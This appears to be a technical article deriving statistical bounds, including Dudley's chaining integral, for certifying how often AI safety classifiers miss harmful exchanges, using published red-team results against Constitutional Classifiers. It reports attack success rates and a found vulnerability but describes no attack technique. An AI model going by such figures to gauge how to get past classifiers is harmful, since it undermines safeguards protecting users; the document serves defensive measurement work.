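# Chaining-based generalisation bounds for certifying the deployment error of safety classifiers from red-team data

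## What is being certified and what red-team data can show

A safety classifier is a trained model that scores a request to an AI system, the system's response, or the whole exchange, and flags it as harmful when the score passes a threshold. Companies run these classifiers alongside large language models to keep users from getting help with, for instance, chemical or biological weapons. A flag usually blocks the answer, but with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, it sends the request to a less capable model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

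Developers of safety classifiers measure how often the classifiers make mistakes largely by red-teaming. They pay people to attack the system, record the exchanges and count the attacks that get through. This count describes a finite set of past attacks, but a developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know the error rate in future use. A certificate is an upper bound on that rate that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions.

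The mathematics behind such bounds predates the systems. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) traces it to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who introduced a way to measure the capacity of a set of classifiers. Chaining came out of parallel work in probability theory. It bounds the largest deviation between observed and true error over a set of classifiers by approximating each classifier through a sequence of increasingly fine covers. No published certificate for a deployed safety classifier appears to rest on chaining, so numbers for one must be newly calculated from published inputs, and such calculations are marked "illustrative".

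### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first stage, a probe, meaning a linear classifier that reads the internal activations of another model, scores every exchange while Claude generates its reply. Claude computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and which reads the reply together with the request. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. Escalation takes some extra computation but doesn't itself cause a refusal, so the developers could set the probe to escalate quite readily. It escalated about 5.5% of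 traffic.

The published figures measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in shadow deployment, a trial on live traffic in which a classifier's flags do not affect users. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries, some of which may well have been harmful. Anthropic also calls it an 87% drop from the first generation of the system. That comparison is rough because the earlier figure, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), was a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the earlier design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic.

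To test attacks, the team set aside about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe, which read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The team had set the probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The 1.4% figure is for a probe working alone on an older model, and no comparable figure has been published for the two-stage system in production. Language models graded the harmfulness of the responses against a rubric, and Cunningham and colleagues note that their scoring rule may understate attack success.

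Red-teamers also attacked the full system live, making about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that earned at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model on more than five of eight target questions. Dividing one by 198,000 gives a discovery rate, which is some indication of how hard the system is to break but not the probability that a harmful exchange gets through. An attack that extracted three answers would not count towards this rate, and an attacker who has found a working method can reuse it as often as they like.

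### Two error rates and two distributions

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a classifier fails to flag. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Developers deliberately trade one against the other. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably benign, so that it misses fewer harmful ones. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, and in testing the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

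Combining the miss rate and the false-positive rate into a single error rate hides the misses. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the miss rate is 2% and the false-positive rate is 0.05%. A million exchanges then contain 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier misses 2, and 999,900 harmless ones, of which it flags about 500. The overall error rate is 0.0502%, and false positives make up more than 99% of it. Doubling the miss rate raises the overall rate only to 0.0504%. Switching the classifier off lowers it to 0.01%, because the 100 missed exchanges are then the only errors. A certificate that overall error is below 0.1% would still hold for a classifier that missed every harmful exchange and kept the same false-positive rate.

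Deployment error, the expected error in real use, thus needs separate statements for misses and false positives, which are also estimated from different data. Let $P$ be the distribution of deployment traffic, which gives the probability that real users produce each possible exchange, and let $Q$ be the distribution of red-team data. A developer can estimate false positives from ordinary traffic, which comes from $P$ or something close to it. Misses are harder to estimate because harmful exchanges are rare in ordinary traffic and the ones the classifier let through are not marked. Red-team data contain many harmful exchanges, but these come from $Q$.

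For a classifier $f$, let $R_P(f)$ be the miss rate on harmful exchanges from $P$, let $R_Q(f)$ be the miss rate on harmful exchanges from $Q$, and let $\hat R_S(f)$ be the observed miss rate on a red-team sample $S$ of $n$ exchanges. Then

$$R_P(f)-\hat R_S(f)=\underbrace{\big[R_P(f)-R_Q(f)\big]}_{\text{effect of distribution shift}}+\underbrace{\big[R_Q(f)-\hat R_S(f)\big]}_{\text{generalisation gap}}.$$

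This identity only adds and subtracts $R_Q(f)$, but it shows what a theorem about sampling can bound. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error on a sample and the expected error under the distribution the sample was drawn from. Chaining bounds only this gap. Distribution shift is any difference between $Q$ and $P$, and a larger sample from $Q$ does not change the effect of this shift.

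Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split a change in error in much the same way. They repeated the procedure earlier researchers had used to collect two image-recognition test sets, then ran existing models on the new images. Their three terms cover the tuning of models to the old test set, the difference between the two distributions, and random sampling. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, of which random sampling could explain about one point.

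### A classifier fixed in advance

Suppose the developers fix the classifier before anyone looks at the sample, and suppose the exchanges are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), so that each is a separate draw from the harmful part of $Q$. Every exchange then yields a 1 for a miss or a 0 for a catch, and the observed miss rate is the average of $n$ flips of a coin with bias $R_Q(f)$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that this average comes out misleadingly low:

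$$\Pr\big[R_Q(f)-\hat R_S(f)\ge\varepsilon\big]\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To prove the bound, let $D$ be the sum over the sampled exchanges of $R_Q(f)$ minus the 0 or 1 recorded for each exchange. For any $\lambda>0$, Markov's inequality gives $\Pr[D\ge n\varepsilon]\le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda D}$. Because the exchanges are independent, the expectation is a product of $n$ factors, one for each term of $D$. Each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ because each term has mean zero and lies in an interval of length one. The right-hand side is therefore at most $e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon+n\lambda^2/8}$, which is smallest at $\lambda=4\varepsilon$, and this choice gives the stated bound.

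Setting the right-hand side equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ turns the inequality into a certificate. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_Q(f)\le\hat R_S(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The confidence level $1-\delta$ describes the procedure. If a developer repeated the red-teaming many times with fresh samples, at least 95% of the certificates issued at the 95% level would be true.

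With the probe's figures ($n=7{,}000$, observed rate 1.4%, $\delta=0.05$), the illustrative margin is 1.5 percentage points, and the certificate bounds the miss rate under $Q$ at 2.9%. This calculation treats the attack success rate as a miss rate and the exchanges as i.i.d. The i.i.d. assumption is generous because one red-teamer may contribute many similar attacks. Exact binomial bounds are tighter when the error rate is this close to zero. Hoeffding's margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so a developer would need about 1.5 million exchanges to reduce it to 0.1 points. If real attackers were skilled enough to push the miss rate 10 points above its value under $Q$, the deployment miss rate could be 12.9% even though the 2.9% certificate was correct.

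### A classifier chosen with the data

The argument fails when the classifier is trained on the same data. Hoeffding's inequality covers one given classification rule, but a developer wants assurance about the rule that looked best on the data (Bloch, Davenport and Romberg, 2024, lecture notes).

The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 classifiers each decide by independent coin flips whether to flag each of 100 harmful exchanges, so each has a true miss rate of 50%. A classifier picked in advance has about a 0.09% chance of an observed miss rate of 34% or less, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 has such a rate is about 59%. A developer who keeps the best performer will therefore probably report a miss rate of 34% or less for a classifier that guesses at random. An extreme case is a classifier that stores its training attacks and flags only those, which has an observed miss rate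 of zero on them but misses nearly all new attacks.

The coin-flip step fails when the classifier depends on the whole sample. Whether the classifier misses exchange number 5 then depends on the other exchanges, so the terms are no longer independent. Their average is also no longer centred on the chosen classifier's true miss rate, because the choice favoured classifiers whose errors happened to fall outside the sample.

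Uniform convergence is the classical repair. Call the set of classifiers that training could have returned the hypothesis class $\mathcal F$. Instead of bounding the gap for one member, bound it for every member at once:

$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(R_Q(f)-\hat R_S(f)\big)\ge\varepsilon\Big]\le\delta.$$

If this holds, the bound covers any classifier the developer chooses from the class, regardless of how they chose it or how closely the choice followed the sample.

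For a class of $N$ classifiers the union bound is enough. The chance that at least one of $N$ bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, here $Ne^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and so the margin becomes

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The size of the class enters only through its logarithm. The table gives illustrative margins for $n=7{,}000$ and 95% confidence.

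| Hypothesis class | Number of classifiers $N$ | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, fixed in advance | 1 | 1.5 |
| A short list of variants | 20 | 2.1 |
| A large automated search | 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| Every probe with 188,416 weights of 16 bits each | $2^{3{,}014{,}656}$ | 1,222 |

Choosing from a short list adds little to the margin. This matters for the 1.4% because it is the lowest of several results from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared probes that read different numbers of layers on the same exchanges. Twenty such variants would add 0.6 points. The margin in the last row is 1,222 points, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The size used in that row comes from an example in the same paper, a probe on all 46 layers of the open model Gemma 3 27B with 4,096 activations in each. That row applies to a probe judged on the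 exchanges that trained it, and the 7,000 exchanges were not used in training. But Cunningham and colleagues did use them to tune the weights with which they combined pairs of classifiers. A weight can take any value between 0 and 1, so $N$ is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound.

### Infinite classes

An infinite class may still produce few patterns of error on a finite sample. For example, a fixed scoring model with a variable threshold gives infinitely many classifiers. On $n$ harmful exchanges ranked by score, each classifier misses the lowest $k$ for some $k$ between 0 and $n$, so there are only $n+1$ patterns. Counting patterns is not enough by itself, because the term $R_Q(f)$ depends on all the exchanges that $Q$ could produce.

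Symmetrisation removes that term. Imagine a second sample $S'$ of the same size from the same distribution, which nobody has to collect. Write $\ell_f(z_i)$ for the 0 or 1 that classifier $f$ earns on exchange $z_i$, and let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ be random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Then

$$\mathbb E\sup_{f}\big[R_Q(f)-\hat R_S(f)\big]\le\mathbb E\sup_{f}\big[\hat R_{S'}(f)-\hat R_S(f)\big]\le 2\,\mathbb E\sup_{f}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell_f(z_i).$$

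The first inequality holds because $R_Q(f)$ is the average of $\hat R_{S'}(f)$ over all possible second samples, and the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema. For the second, we pair the $i$-th exchange of $S$ with the $i$-th of $S'$. Both come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes no probability, and we can let a coin flip decide each swap. Splitting the signed sum into its $S$ and $S'$ parts gives the factor 2. *A second look at the theory of generalization* uses a variant that fixes $2n$ points, divides them at random into two sets of $n$ and compares the errors on the two sets. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof of this argument, among others.

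The last expression, without the factor 2, is the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$. It measures how well the best member of the class correlates, on average, with random signs attached to the sample. A single fixed classifier has complexity 0. If the sample has two exchanges and the class contains one classifier that catches both and one that misses both, the best signed average is 1 for the signs $(+,+)$ and 0 for the other three combinations, so the complexity is 1/4. Adding classifiers that miss only the first exchange or only the second changes the four values to 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which raises the complexity to 1/2. A class that can produce every pattern of error has complexity 1/2 however large the sample, so the bound is 1, which is vacuous.

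In principle, the quantity can be estimated by simulation. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes flipping about half the sample's labels at random, finding the classifier that best fits the result, recording the fit and repeating. For a large network, each repetition requires a full training run, and a run that stops short of the best fit underestimates the complexity.

For errors that count as 0 or 1, the resulting guarantee is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $f$ in the class,

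$$R_Q(f)\le\hat R_S(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves the bound by adding a concentration step to symmetrisation. Replacing one exchange in the sample changes the largest gap by at most $1/n$, so the gap stays near its expected value, and the last term of the bound accounts for the remaining fluctuation. The bound is slightly looser if it uses the complexity of the actual sample instead of the average over samples.

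For the class of thresholds the complexity has a nearly exact value, which makes it a good test of cruder methods. Rank the exchanges by score. The signed sum over the lowest $k$ is the position of a random walk after $k$ steps, so the complexity is the expected highest point of an $n$-step walk divided by $n$, or about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. With $n=7{,}000$ that is 0.0095. Counting patterns does worse. The expected maximum of $N$ signed averages of this kind is at most $\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$, and with $N=7{,}001$ the result is 0.025. (For thresholds alone, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bypasses the complexity term altogether and gives the same 1.5-point margin as for one fixed classifier. It depends on the ranking and does not carry over to probes with many free weights.)

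Counting gives such a loose bound because it treats every pattern as a separate chance for the sample to mislead. Two thresholds that disagree on three exchanges out of 7,000 are nearly the same classifier, so a sample that underestimates the error of one will tend to underestimate the error of the other. Covering numbers account for this. Let the distance between two classifiers be the share of the sample on which their errors differ. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of classifiers such that every member of the class lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. At a distance of 1%, 50 well-spaced thresholds cover the whole class. Classes with more free parameters need far more. Covering a ball of radius 1 to within 0.1 takes at least 100 points in two dimensions and at least ten billion in ten.

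A cover gives a bound in two parts, one for the distance to the nearest member of the cover and one for the union bound over its members:

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)\le\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\varepsilon)}{2n}}.$$

Making the cover finer shrinks the distance term but increases the entropy term. For thresholds on 7,000 exchanges, a distance of 0.2% is close to the best compromise. It takes 242 thresholds and gives 0.022, which improves on 0.025 but is still more than twice the value from the random walk. The cover has merged nearly identical thresholds, but the union bound still counts all 242 members in full, even though many differ from their neighbours on less than half a percent of the sample. Chaining corrects for this by using covers at many scales, so that a small difference between classifiers adds only a small amount to the bound. Dudley's entropy integral is the sum of those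 amounts.

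## Dudley's entropy integral

### What a single cover wastes

*Sub-Gaussian Processes and Chaining* (Duchi, 2021) calls covering the class at a single scale a "naive idea". For thresholds on 7,000 exchanges, this method gave a bound of 0.022, while the random walk gave 0.0095.

Neighbouring thresholds in that cover disagree on only 29 exchanges, so the signed averages of their errors differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{29}/7{,}000$, or about 0.0008. This standard deviation would be about eleven times as large for unrelated classifiers, but the union bound is the same in both cases.

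To exploit the likeness, chaining needs a distance that matches the size of these fluctuations. Let $\mathcal G$ be a set of functions on exchanges, for instance the losses of every classifier in the hypothesis class, and define

$$d(g,h)=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(g(z_i)-h(z_i)\big)^2}.$$

When the losses are 0 or 1, this is the square root of the share of exchanges on which the two classifiers differ, so classifiers that disagree on 1% of the sample now lie 0.1 apart. The square root makes the distance proportional to the noise: the signed average of $g-h$ has a standard deviation of exactly $d(g,h)/\sqrt n$. From here on, $N(\varepsilon)$ is the covering number in this distance. Call the distance of $g$ from the zero function its size, and let $c$ be the largest size in the class. The bound from one cover then reads

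$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)\le\varepsilon+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\varepsilon)}{n}}.$$

The waste is in the factor $c$, which takes no account of how close the members of the cover lie to one another.

### Building the chain

The argument needs one lemma about finite sets, usually called Massart's lemma. If a set contains $M$ functions, each of size at most $r$, then

$$\mathbb E\max_{g}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(z_i)\le r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{n}}.$$

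The proof resembles that of Hoeffding's inequality. Let $X_g$ be the signed average of $g$, and let $\lambda>0$. Averaging over a random sign turns $e^{\lambda\sigma_i g(z_i)/n}$ into a hyperbolic cosine, which is at most $e^{\lambda^2g(z_i)^2/(2n^2)}$. Multiplying over the $n$ exchanges gives $\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda X_g}\le e^{\lambda^2r^2/(2n)}$. The exponential of the maximum is at most the sum of the $M$ exponentials, so $\mathbb E\max_g X_g\le(\ln M)/\lambda+\lambda r^2/(2n)$. Setting $\lambda=\sqrt{2n\ln M}/r$ gives the lemma.

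What matters for chaining is that the bound is proportional to $r$. A large set of small functions can have a small maximum.

The construction below follows the *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound*. Start at radius $c$ and halve it repeatedly, so that $\alpha_j=c/2^j$. For each $j\ge1$, take a smallest cover of the class at radius $\alpha_j$, which has $N(\alpha_j)$ members. At $j=0$ the zero function is enough by itself, because every function in the class lies within $c$ of it. Now pick any $g$ in the class. Let $g_j$ be its nearest neighbour in the $j$-th cover, with $g_0=0$, and stop at some level $J$. Then

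$$g=(g-g_J)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(g_j-g_{j-1}).$$

The sum telescopes to $g_J$ because each intermediate function appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sequence $g_0,g_1,\dots,g_J$ is the chain, and each difference $g_j-g_{j-1}$ is a link. The signed average of $g$ is the sum of the signed averages of its links and of the remainder $g-g_J$. Since the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, we can bound the links at each level and the remainder separately.

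The remainder is the easy part. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its signed average is never more than its size, which is at most $\alpha_J$.

For the links at level $j$, Massart's lemma needs their size and their number. Both ends of the link lie near $g$, one within $\alpha_j$ and the other within $\alpha_{j-1}=2\alpha_j$, so the triangle inequality puts the size of the link at no more than $3\alpha_j$. A link joins a member of one cover to a member of the next, so there are at most $N(\alpha_j)N(\alpha_{j-1})$ of them, and this is at most $N(\alpha_j)^2$. The class may be infinite, but its chains share a finite stock of links at each level. The lemma gives

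$$3\alpha_j\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\alpha_j)^2}{n}}=6\,\alpha_j\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\alpha_j)}{n}}.$$

Finer levels have more links, but the links are shorter, and the number enters only through the square root of a logarithm.

It remains to turn the sum over levels into an integral. The gap between consecutive radii is $\alpha_j-\alpha_{j+1}=\alpha_j/2$. The covering number can only fall as the radius grows, so throughout this gap $\sqrt{\ln N(\tau)}$ is at least its value at $\alpha_j$. A rectangle of that height thus fits under the curve:

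$$\alpha_j\sqrt{\ln N(\alpha_j)}\le2\int_{\alpha_{j+1}}^{\alpha_j}\sqrt{\ln N(\tau)}\,d\tau.$$

Adding the levels joins the integrals end to end, from $\alpha_{J+1}$ up to $\alpha_1=c/2$. To stop near a chosen scale $\alpha$, let $J$ be the last level with $\alpha_J>2\alpha$. Then $\alpha_J\le4\alpha$ and $\alpha_{J+1}>\alpha$, which gives the truncated form of Dudley's bound:

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)\le\inf_{\alpha}\left\{4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^{c/2}\sqrt{\ln N(\tau)}\,d\tau\right\}.$$

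The infimum is over $0<\alpha<c/2$. The constant 12 is the product of a factor of 3 from the size of a link, a factor of 2 from the number of links and the lemma's own constant, and a factor of 2 from replacing the sum with an integral. When the integral converges at zero, letting $\alpha$ tend to zero removes the first term and leaves the classical entropy integral.

The constant matters a good deal. For thresholds on 7,000 exchanges, subtracting ½ from every loss makes $c=1/2$ without changing the complexity, and the formula then gives about 0.07 (illustrative). That is three times the bound from a single cover and seven times the value from the random walk. A chain designed for thresholds, which halves an interval at each step, gives about 0.04. The formula's bound, about $5.9/\sqrt n$, lacks the logarithm in the bound from counting patterns, $\sqrt{\ln(n+1)/(2n)}$, but is smaller than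 it only at more than $10^{30}$ exchanges.

### How fast the bound shrinks

Chaining is chiefly valuable for its rates, meaning how the bound falls as the sample grows. The table leaves out constants.

| Metric entropy $\ln N(\varepsilon)$ | One cover | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\sqrt{d\ln(n)/n}$ | $\sqrt{d/n}$ |
| $1/\varepsilon$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | $\ln(n)/\sqrt n$ |
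| $1/\varepsilon^4$ | $n^{-1/6}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ |

Classes with $d$ free weights typically have entropy of the form $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. A single cover needs a distance term of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, and at that scale the entropy contains a factor $\ln n$. Chaining avoids this factor because it integrates the square root of the entropy over all scales, and $\int_0^1\sqrt{\ln(1/\tau)}\,d\tau$ converges to about 0.89.

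Rinaldo and Choe (2016), in *Lecture 18*, work this out for classes with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension $\nu$ is the largest number of points that the class can divide into flagged and unflagged in every possible way; for thresholds it is 1. Whatever the distribution of the data, the entropy of such a class grows like $2\nu\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and chaining improves the rate from $\sqrt{\nu\ln(n)/n}$ to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$. At $n=100{,}000$, the removed factor $\sqrt{\ln n}$ is about 3.4, less than the constant 12 that chaining introduces.

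The gain is larger for richer classes. Suppose the entropy is $\varepsilon^{-p}$. Links at radius $\alpha_j$ then contribute an amount proportional to $\alpha_j^{1-p/2}$. With $p$ below 2, this shrinks geometrically as the links get finer, so a few coarse levels dominate and the bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$. With $p=2$, every level contributes equally. The number of levels worth including grows like $\ln n$, and the bound is therefore of order $\ln(n)/\sqrt n$. (The *Note* gives $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$ for this case, but its own integral yields $\ln(n)/\sqrt n$.)

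When $p$ is above 2, the finest links contribute most and the classical integral is infinite. Starting the integral at $\alpha$ makes the bound finite. The integral term is then of order $\alpha^{1-p/2}/\sqrt n$, which balances $4\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is near $n^{-1/p}$, so the bound is of order $n^{-1/p}$. A single cover achieves only $n^{-1/(p+2)}$. Both rates are slow when $p$ is large. With $p=10$, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as much data with chaining and 4,096 times as much with a single cover. Functions of $p$ variables whose slope is at most 1 have entropy of this kind, so the rate worsens quickly with the number of inputs.

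Entropy of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ arises for linear predictors with many inputs and limited weights. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, treat the case in which the absolute values of the $d$ weights sum to at most $R$ and each input has a mean square of at most 1 on the sample. They use Maurey's argument to show that the covering number of these predictors is at most $(2d+1)^{\lceil R^2/\varepsilon^2\rceil}$. Any such predictor is a weighted average of $2d+1$ building blocks: each input multiplied by $R$ or by $-R$, and the zero function. If we draw $k$ blocks at random according to the weights in this average, the expected squared distance between their mean and the original predictor is at most $R^2/k$. When $k\ge R^2/\varepsilon^2$, at least one such mean therefore lies within $\varepsilon$ of the predictor. There are at most $(2d+1)^k$ such means, so the entropy grows only logarithmically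 with the number of inputs.

Here too, because of the constants, chaining improves on a single cover only when $n$ is large. For an illustrative class with $c=1$ and entropy exactly $1/\varepsilon^2$, a single cover gives a bound of 0.13 at $n=100{,}000$, while chaining gives 0.19. The two bounds are equal at a little under 900,000 examples, and at 100 million chaining gives 0.010, compared with 0.024 for a single cover.

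Researchers now often apply the integral to only part of a class. In *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, van der Laan (2026) bounds the regret of a trained predictor, which is its expected loss minus that of the best predictor in the class. This only requires controlling predictors near the best one, whose fluctuations are smaller, so the rates improve. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, obtain an error of order $r/n$ for least-squares regression on data of rank $r$, where a bound over the whole class would give about $\sqrt{r/n}$. But a regret bound alone cannot certify the miss rate. If the best probe in the class misses 20% of attacks, a probe with almost no regret also misses about 20%.

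### The ramp loss

The bound requires a cover of the probe's losses, which is harder to construct than a cover of its weights. A small change in the weights changes every score only slightly, but if a harmful exchange scores just above the threshold, that can turn a catch into a miss and raise the 0–1 loss from 0 to 1. When many exchanges score close to the threshold, two probes with nearly equal weights can have very different miss rates. The VC dimension still gives a cover of the 0–1 losses, but for a linear probe this dimension grows with the number of weights.

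The usual remedy is to replace the 0–1 loss with a ramp loss. Let $m$ be the margin, meaning how far a score lies on the correct side of the threshold. For a harmful exchange this is the score minus the threshold, and it is negative for a clear miss. Fix a number $\gamma>0$ and set

$$\phi_\gamma(m)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }m\le0,\\1-m/\gamma&\text{if }0<m<\gamma,\\0&\text{if }m\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

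The ramp loss is 1 for a miss, as before, 0 for a catch with a margin of at least $\gamma$, and between 0 and 1 for a catch with a smaller margin. It is never below the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on its expected value is also an upper bound on the miss rate. Its slope is at most $1/\gamma$, so two probes whose scores differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$ have ramp losses that differ by at most $\varepsilon$. A cover of the scores at radius $\gamma\varepsilon$ therefore yields a cover of the losses at radius $\varepsilon$.

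There is also a route that avoids covers. The contraction lemma shows that passing a class of functions through a fixed function of slope at most $L$ multiplies its Rademacher complexity by at most $L$. Let $\mathcal S$ be the class of scores minus thresholds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every probe in the class satisfies

$$R_Q(f)\le\hat M_\gamma(f)+\frac2\gamma\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal S)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

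where $\hat M_\gamma(f)$ is the share of harmful exchanges in the sample with a margin below $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the complexity term but counts more narrow catches as misses. The developer must choose $\gamma$ before seeing the scores, or else allow for the choice with a union bound over the values considered.

### A linear probe

A probe on one layer of a language model is about the simplest safety classifier in use, and its bound can be calculated without dropping any constants. This illustration uses $d=4{,}096$ activations, the layer width in the earlier Gemma example, and $n=100{,}000$ harmful exchanges, 14 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues set aside. The activation vectors $x$ and weight vectors $w$ have length at most 1, the score is $w\cdot x$, the threshold is zero and $\gamma=0.1$.

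The first method counts dimensions. Two probes with weights $w$ and $w'$ give scores that differ by at most $\lVert w-w'\rVert$, so covering the unit ball of weights covers the scores. A comparison of volumes shows how many points this takes. Place as many points in the ball as possible with every pair more than $\varepsilon$ apart. These points form a cover, since otherwise there would be room for another. Balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around them do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius $1+\varepsilon/2$. Dividing the volumes gives

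$$N(\varepsilon)\le\Big(1+\frac2\varepsilon\Big)^d\le\Big(\frac3\varepsilon\Big)^d\quad\text{for }\varepsilon\le1.$$

Put this into the classical integral, with 1 as a simple upper limit. The integral $\int_0^1\sqrt{\ln(3/\tau)}\,d\tau$ is about 1.416, and the gap bound contains twice the complexity, so the complexity term is

$$2\cdot12\cdot1.416\,\sqrt{\frac dn}\approx34\sqrt{\frac dn}\approx6.9.$$

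The bound is vacuous. Setting the upper limit to $c/2$ and choosing the best $\alpha$ lowers it to about 3.7, which is still vacuous. These figures leave out the ramp. With the ramp included and $\gamma=0.1$, the truncated formula gives its smallest value at the largest $\alpha$ it allows, where the range of integration is empty, so the covers contribute nothing and the term equals 2.

The second method uses the length of the weights instead of their number. For fixed signs, the weight vector of length at most 1 that best matches them points along $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, so the supremum has an exact value:

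$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal S)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E\,\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\rVert\le\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\le\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

The first inequality holds because the average of a length is at most the square root of the average squared length. Expanding the square leaves cross terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j\,x_i\cdot x_j$, which average to zero because the signs are independent. The number of activations appears nowhere. After contraction, the complexity term is

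$$\frac{2}{\gamma\sqrt n}=\frac{2}{0.1\times316}\approx0.063.$$

The bound from the dimension count falls below 1 only with about 4.7 million exchanges, and reaches 0.063 only with about 1.2 billion. So chaining isn't always the best tool, even for a simple class. It is useful when we can't solve for the supremum, but for a linear class we can solve for it exactly, whereas the covers depend only on how many weight vectors fit in the ball. A better cover would help, since the scores have entropy of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ whatever the dimension. Dudley's integral would still give $\ln(n)/\sqrt n$, with a constant of 6 in front of the logarithm if the entropy is exactly $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ from the direct calculation.

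At 95% confidence the sampling term adds 0.004 to the complexity term of 0.063, so the certificate is the share of attacks with margin below 0.1 plus 6.7 percentage points. A probe fixed before anyone saw the sample would need only the 0.4 points from sampling. The 0.063 depends on generous assumptions. The complexity term could double to 0.13 if training also chose a threshold between −1 and 1. It rises to 0.63 if the margin is 0.01, and to 0.24 if the margin stays at 0.1 but there are only 7,000 exchanges. The margin also has to be measured on the scale where activations and weights have length at most 1. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't improve the bound, because the complexity grows in the same proportion as the margins.

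### Origins and machine-checked proofs

*Maximal Inequalities and Some Applications* (2022) traces metric entropy to work by Andrey Kolmogorov in the 1930s and 1950s, and the lecture notes *MATH 281C* also credit him with pioneering chaining. In a 1967 paper, Richard Dudley proved that a Gaussian process, a family of random variables in which every finite group is jointly normal, has a version with continuous paths if its entropy integral is finite. Michel Talagrand's *Regularity of Gaussian Processes* calls the paper a landmark. Earlier conditions for continuity relied on partitions of the unit interval, whereas Dudley measured the distance between two points of the index set by the standard deviation of the difference between their values. For a safety classifier, the distance between losses on a sample plays the same role.

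The bound on the expected supremum is a separate result, and its usual name is misleading. *Majorizing Measures for the Optimizer* (2020) credits Dudley with this upper bound and Vladimir Sudakov with a lower bound. But Dudley told Koltchinskii, Nickl and Rigollet in *A Conversation with Dick Dudley* (2019) that Sudakov had proved the upper bound too. Dudley said he had edited the Wikipedia article on "Dudley's theorem" to say so. His account is probably more reliable, since he had an incentive to keep the credit.

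*Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) presents the integral alongside Sudakov's lower bound, which shows how far the integral can be from the true expected supremum. For a Gaussian process, the expected supremum is at least a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}$ at every scale $\varepsilon$. The lower bound uses the largest contribution from any one scale, whereas the integral adds the contributions of all scales and is too large for some sets, including certain ellipsoids.

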